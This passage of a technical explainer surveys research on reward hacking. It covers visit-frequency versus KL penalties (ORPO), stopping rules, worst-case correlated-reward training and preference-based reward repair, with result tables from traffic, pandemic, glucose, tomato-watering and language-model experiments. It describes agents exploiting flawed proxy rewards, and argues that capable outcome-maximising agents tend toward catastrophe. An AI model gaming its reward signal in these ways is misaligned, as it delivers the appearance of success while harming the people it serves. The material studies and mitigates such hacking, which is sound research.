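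### Limiting visits or limiting actions

Developers of language models already penalise a policy's distance from a base policy, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. This can miss large changes in behaviour, because small changes in action probabilities can add up over many steps. In the simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that tends to give slightly less insulin than the base policy eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

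Laidlaw and colleagues prove the point with a four-state environment. The true reward is 1 in state 3 and −1 in state 4, and the proxy has these two the wrong way round. In states 1 and 2 the reward functions agree, and the agent can't leave. From state 3 it can move to state 4, where it then stays forever. Take a discount factor of 0.99 and a correlation of 0.5, and suppose the base policy leaves state 3 with probability 0.01 per step. Raising this to 0.02 has the following effects:

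- The discounted share of time in state 4 rises from 12.5% to 16.7%.
- The proxy's average reward rises by 0.083, and the true average falls by the same amount.
- The KL divergence between the actions, averaged over time, is only 0.0003. A penalty on it would need a coefficient above 250 to cancel the proxy's gain.
- The penalty on visits that the bound prescribes is about 0.15, which is more than enough.

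However one scales the penalty on actions, and for almost any measure of divergence, some environment of this kind defeats it.

The two kinds of penalty are equal when a language model's whole answer counts as one action. The state is then the prompt, which comes from a fixed dataset regardless of the policy. A prompt and answer occur together with a frequency equal to the prompt's frequency times the probability of the answer given the prompt. The prompt's frequency cancels when two policies are compared, so the ratio of their visit frequencies equals the ratio of their action probabilities. If each token (a word or part of a word) counts as a separate action, the penalties are still equal for KL divergence, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text.

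Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to diverge for models that hold long conversations or use tools, as Cursor's Composer does. For KL divergence, whether they diverge seems to depend on what counts as the state. If the state is the whole transcript, including the tools' replies, the probabilities of those replies cancel in the ratio and the penalties remain equal. If the state is the condition of a codebase, which many transcripts can produce, the penalties can differ.

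The choice of χ² over KL divergence also matters, because χ² grows much faster as a policy makes some behaviour more common. When a policy makes a behaviour 1,000 times as common, each occurrence adds about 1,000 to χ² but only about 7 (the natural logarithm of 1,000) to the KL divergence. For the move to π00 under the proxy [4, 3; 2, 1], χ² is 1,124 and the KL divergence between visit distributions is 5.3.

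### Results in five environments

Visit frequencies are hard to compute in large environments, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the new policy's state-action pairs from the base policy's. The network's output estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' visit frequencies. Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), uses this estimate to adjust the reward during training.

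They tested ORPO on the traffic simulation and three others. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy omits the political damage lockdowns cause. In the glucose simulation, it gives the price of insulin more weight than the patient's health. In a small grid world, a robot is supposed to water tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered to it. In the fifth test, they trained a language model on the scores of a small reward model (70 million parameters) and used a much larger one (8 billion) as a stand-in for the true reward.

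The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| proxy, best penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.94 | 6.33 |
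| proxy, best penalty on visits | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 | same as for actions | 9.17 |
| true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than its base policy on the true reward, so all five proxies were hacked under the new definition. Penalties on visits worked better than penalties on actions in all four environments where the two differ. χ² usually did at least as well as KL, though KL gave the best pandemic result. In the language model experiment, another model compared the trained model's answers with the base policy's and chose the trained model's 52.8% of the time with χ² and 51.5% with KL. One of the five KL runs fell to 11.9%, while the worst χ² run reached 52.0%.

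These results use the best strength for each kind of penalty, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose by looking at the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that a designer couldn't do this. The choice matters a great deal, since with a quarter of the best strength the traffic result was −54.35, almost as bad as with no penalty.

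### Low error on the training data

Learned reward functions tend to satisfy the correlation requirement, because developers fit them to behaviour from a base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the mean squared error on this data is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 1 − ε. Low error on this data does not guarantee that a reward model is safe to optimise.

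Fluri and colleagues developed a theory of why this conclusion is wrong. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), Fluri and colleagues measure the damage by normalised regret, which is the shortfall from the best possible value divided by the range from best to worst. A value of 0 is optimal, and 1 is the worst possible result.

Suppose an algorithm learned the proxy [4, 3; 2, 1] from the behaviour of the policy that moves with probability 0.999. The proxy's mean squared error is 0.008, only 3% of the variance, yet optimising it leads to π00, which has a normalised regret of 1. The one wrong entry is off by 4, but its state-action pair makes up 0.05% of the data. If a pair has a share w of the data, its reward can be wrong by as much as √(mean squared error/w), which is exactly 4 here. If the base policy stayed put a thousand times less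 often, the mean squared error would be a thousand times smaller, but the optimised policy would be just as bad.

Low error guarantees low regret if the error is small compared with the share of the rarest pair, but few datasets meet that condition in a large environment. The bound handles this by accounting for how far the new policy has moved. For the switch to π00, it allows a loss of up to 4.01 standard deviations, and the actual loss is 3.96.

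### When to stop optimising

Another way to stay near the starting policy is to stop training early. Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically why true value often rises at first and then falls. They consider steepest ascent, which changes the visit counts in the direction that raises the proxy value fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, this also raises the true value until the path meets the edge of the polytope. The path must then follow the edge, which may lower the true value. This is the same angle that STARC uses, measured after removing shaping.

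The stopping rule requires an upper limit θ on this angle. The rate of a training step is the increase in proxy value divided by the distance the visit counts move. Training should stop before the first step whose rate is less than sin θ times the highest possible rate. (The paper's pseudocode reverses this inequality.) Until then, value cannot fall under any true reward function within angle θ of the proxy. Under steepest ascent the rate never rises, so this stopping point also has the best worst-case value along the path.

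Take R2 as the proxy, R1 as the true reward and the coin-tossing policy as the start. The path has two stretches.

| Stretch | Rate under R2 | Value under R1 |
|---|---|---|
| from the start to the policy that moves from state 0 with probability 2/3 and always from state 1 | 2.19 | rises from 3 to 4 |
| from there along the edge to π10 | 1.07 | rises from 4 to 5 |

The angle between R1 and R2 is 48 degrees, so the threshold is 2.19 × sin 48° = 1.63. The rule stops training at the edge and gives up the last increase in true value. It is this cautious because a designer who knows only the angle can't tell whether the true reward is R1 or the table [8, −1; 6, −13], which makes the same angle with R2. Over the same two stretches, value under that table rises from 0 to 7.5 and then falls to 5. With a limit below 29 degrees, the rule would let training continue to π10.

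In the experiments with random reward functions, the rule prevented every fall in true value. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the limit on the angle is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and training may lower true value as much as it would without the rule.

### Planning for the worst correlated reward

ORPO needs the correlation r to set its penalty. Liu and colleagues use r to ask a different question: of all reward functions that have this correlation with the proxy, which would be worst for a given policy? They then train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst one. The worst case has an exact formula, with all quantities in the same units as before:

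true gain ≥ r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

This bound is never weaker than the earlier one. For a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, it guarantees a true gain of 0.9 instead of 0.63 at a correlation of 0.9, and 0.5 instead of 0.27 at a correlation of 0.5. The improvement is smaller in less extreme cases, such as the move from the coin-tossing policy to π10, where the guaranteed value under R1 rises from 3.35 to 3.4.

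In the same five environments, the method did better than ORPO in the worst case. Under the actual true reward, it scored higher than ORPO on the pandemic and glucose tasks and lower on the other three. A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and braking. A designer can see from its worst-case weights which features an agent could exploit.

The base policy has a worst-case score of 0 by the formula. The trained policies scored −268 on traffic, −63 on the pandemic and −1.7 on glucose, so the theorem did not guarantee that any of them would match the base policy. They did beat it under the true reward, even without that guarantee.

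Nor does the method remove the need to know r. On the glucose task, where the base policy scored −79.7 thousand, the result depended heavily on the assumed correlation:

| Assumed correlation | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −169.3 |
| 0.4 | −113.5 |
| 0.6 | −95.9 |
| 0.7 | −51.7 |
| 0.8 | −33.3 |
| 0.9 | −48.2 |

Every assumed correlation up to 0.6 produced a policy worse than the base policy, so assuming a low correlation is not necessarily cautious. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that neither their method nor ORPO has a principled way to choose r. They suggest estimating it from true rewards, perhaps supplied by experts, for a sample of the base policy's behaviour. With 100 independent samples and a measured correlation of 0.6, the standard 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.71. At the lower end, the original bound gives a positive guarantee only for policies that achieve at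 least 89% of the highest possible proxy gain.

### Repairing the proxy when the base policy is poor

A guarantee of doing no worse than the base policy is of little use if the base policy is bad. Laidlaw and colleagues show that when the bound is positive, a near-optimal base policy leads to a near-optimal result, but a poor one does not guarantee this. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* addresses this case by using the reference policy only for comparison. Its method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, lets the trained policy move far from the reference and changes the proxy instead.

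Many different corrections to the proxy would match people's preferences between the two policies' trajectories, so the loss for learning the correction has three parts:

- The corrected proxy should agree with the preferences.
- Where the original proxy already ranked a pair of trajectories correctly, the correction should be close to 0 on both.
- Where it ranked a pair wrongly, the correction should be close to 0 on the preferred trajectory. This favours lowering the reward of the bad trajectory over raising that of the good one.

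The last part suits proxies that are too optimistic, meaning they never give less than the true reward. One such proxy for R1 is [4, 3; 2, 1]. Training on it produces π00, and a person would prefer almost any other policy to π00. The loss then favours reducing the reward for staying in state 0, the only wrong entry. The method gives less weight to the second and third parts as preferences accumulate, so that it can also correct proxies that are too pessimistic.

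For finite environments in which returns are linear in known features, the paper proves that a variant with extra exploration has total regret as low as that of earlier methods that learn a reward from preferences alone, up to constant factors. A good starting proxy therefore doesn't improve the theoretical guarantee, but in the experiments it greatly reduced the number of preferences needed. The drawback is that people must judge the behaviour of a policy that may be hacking its reward, which is easier in a simulator than in a hospital.

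### The price of staying close

A penalty on visits limits good changes as well as bad ones. The argument that keeps the proxy gain below √χ² also applies to the true gain, so improving by two standard deviations requires a χ² of at least 4. The penalty is infinite for anything the base policy never does. The policy that solves climate change, which made the original definition look too strict, is no longer a counterexample, but an agent under this penalty could never find it.

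The improvement lost to the penalty varies by task. The best visit penalty achieved 84% of the possible improvement on traffic and 86% on glucose, but only 21% on the pandemic, with possible improvement defined as the gap in true reward between the base policy and the agent trained on the true reward. On the tomato task, it did better than training on the true reward, so that agent was evidently not optimal.

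The penalty may also fail to exclude behaviour that it should. Liu and colleagues found that agents trained with ORPO still sometimes visited state-action pairs that the base policy never did. They attribute this to training the network that estimates the visit ratio too little. Training it more reduced these visits. But on the pandemic and glucose tasks the network detected none for any policy, and they suspect that it may have missed rare ones.

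### Measuring harm from "no agent deployed"

Regret measures a policy against the best policy, so it tells us little about harm. Under R1, a policy with a value of 4 has a normalised regret of 0.25. That policy is an improvement for a designer who starts from the coin-tossing policy, but a loss for one who starts from the policy that almost always moves. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* therefore uses a baseline value, which is the value that results if nobody deploys an agent, and defines anything below it as harmful.

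The value of a base policy differs from the value of having no agent, because a base policy already acts. If a language model does harm before reinforcement learning, it sets a low threshold, and the trained model could pass it and still leave people worse off than they would be with no model.

Falling below the baseline isn't always a catastrophe, since a robot that knocks over a vase does so too. To grade the harm, Marklund and colleagues add a second reference point, the orthogonal value. It is the expected value of a course of events unrelated to what people want, which they define as the one with the shortest description as a computer program. In the building game Minecraft, for example, it could be a world of randomly chosen blocks, with no trace of the city that the players had built. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

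V ≤ η · (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) · (baseline value).

At η = 1, the agent has undone all the benefits of past and continuing human activity. In a 48 × 48 grid world where people have already moved close to a desirable state and continue to approach it, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance below 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic. About 4.1 of the baseline value comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from further progress. Marklund and colleagues prefer this scale to one that ends at the worst possible value because only a malicious agent would aim for that value, and they are concerned with agents that do damage while pursuing something else.

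Both reference points average over the designer's uncertainty about the environment and about their own preferences, so they are easier to calculate in a grid environment than in the real world. The orthogonal value also depends on the programming language, although Marklund and colleagues expect all common languages to give similar results.

In the companion paper *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use a similar scale to study how much optimisation is safe. They argue that in complex environments, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed reward based only on outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Random behaviour is safe under their conditions. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over, whereas a superintelligent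 robot with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal. They prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.
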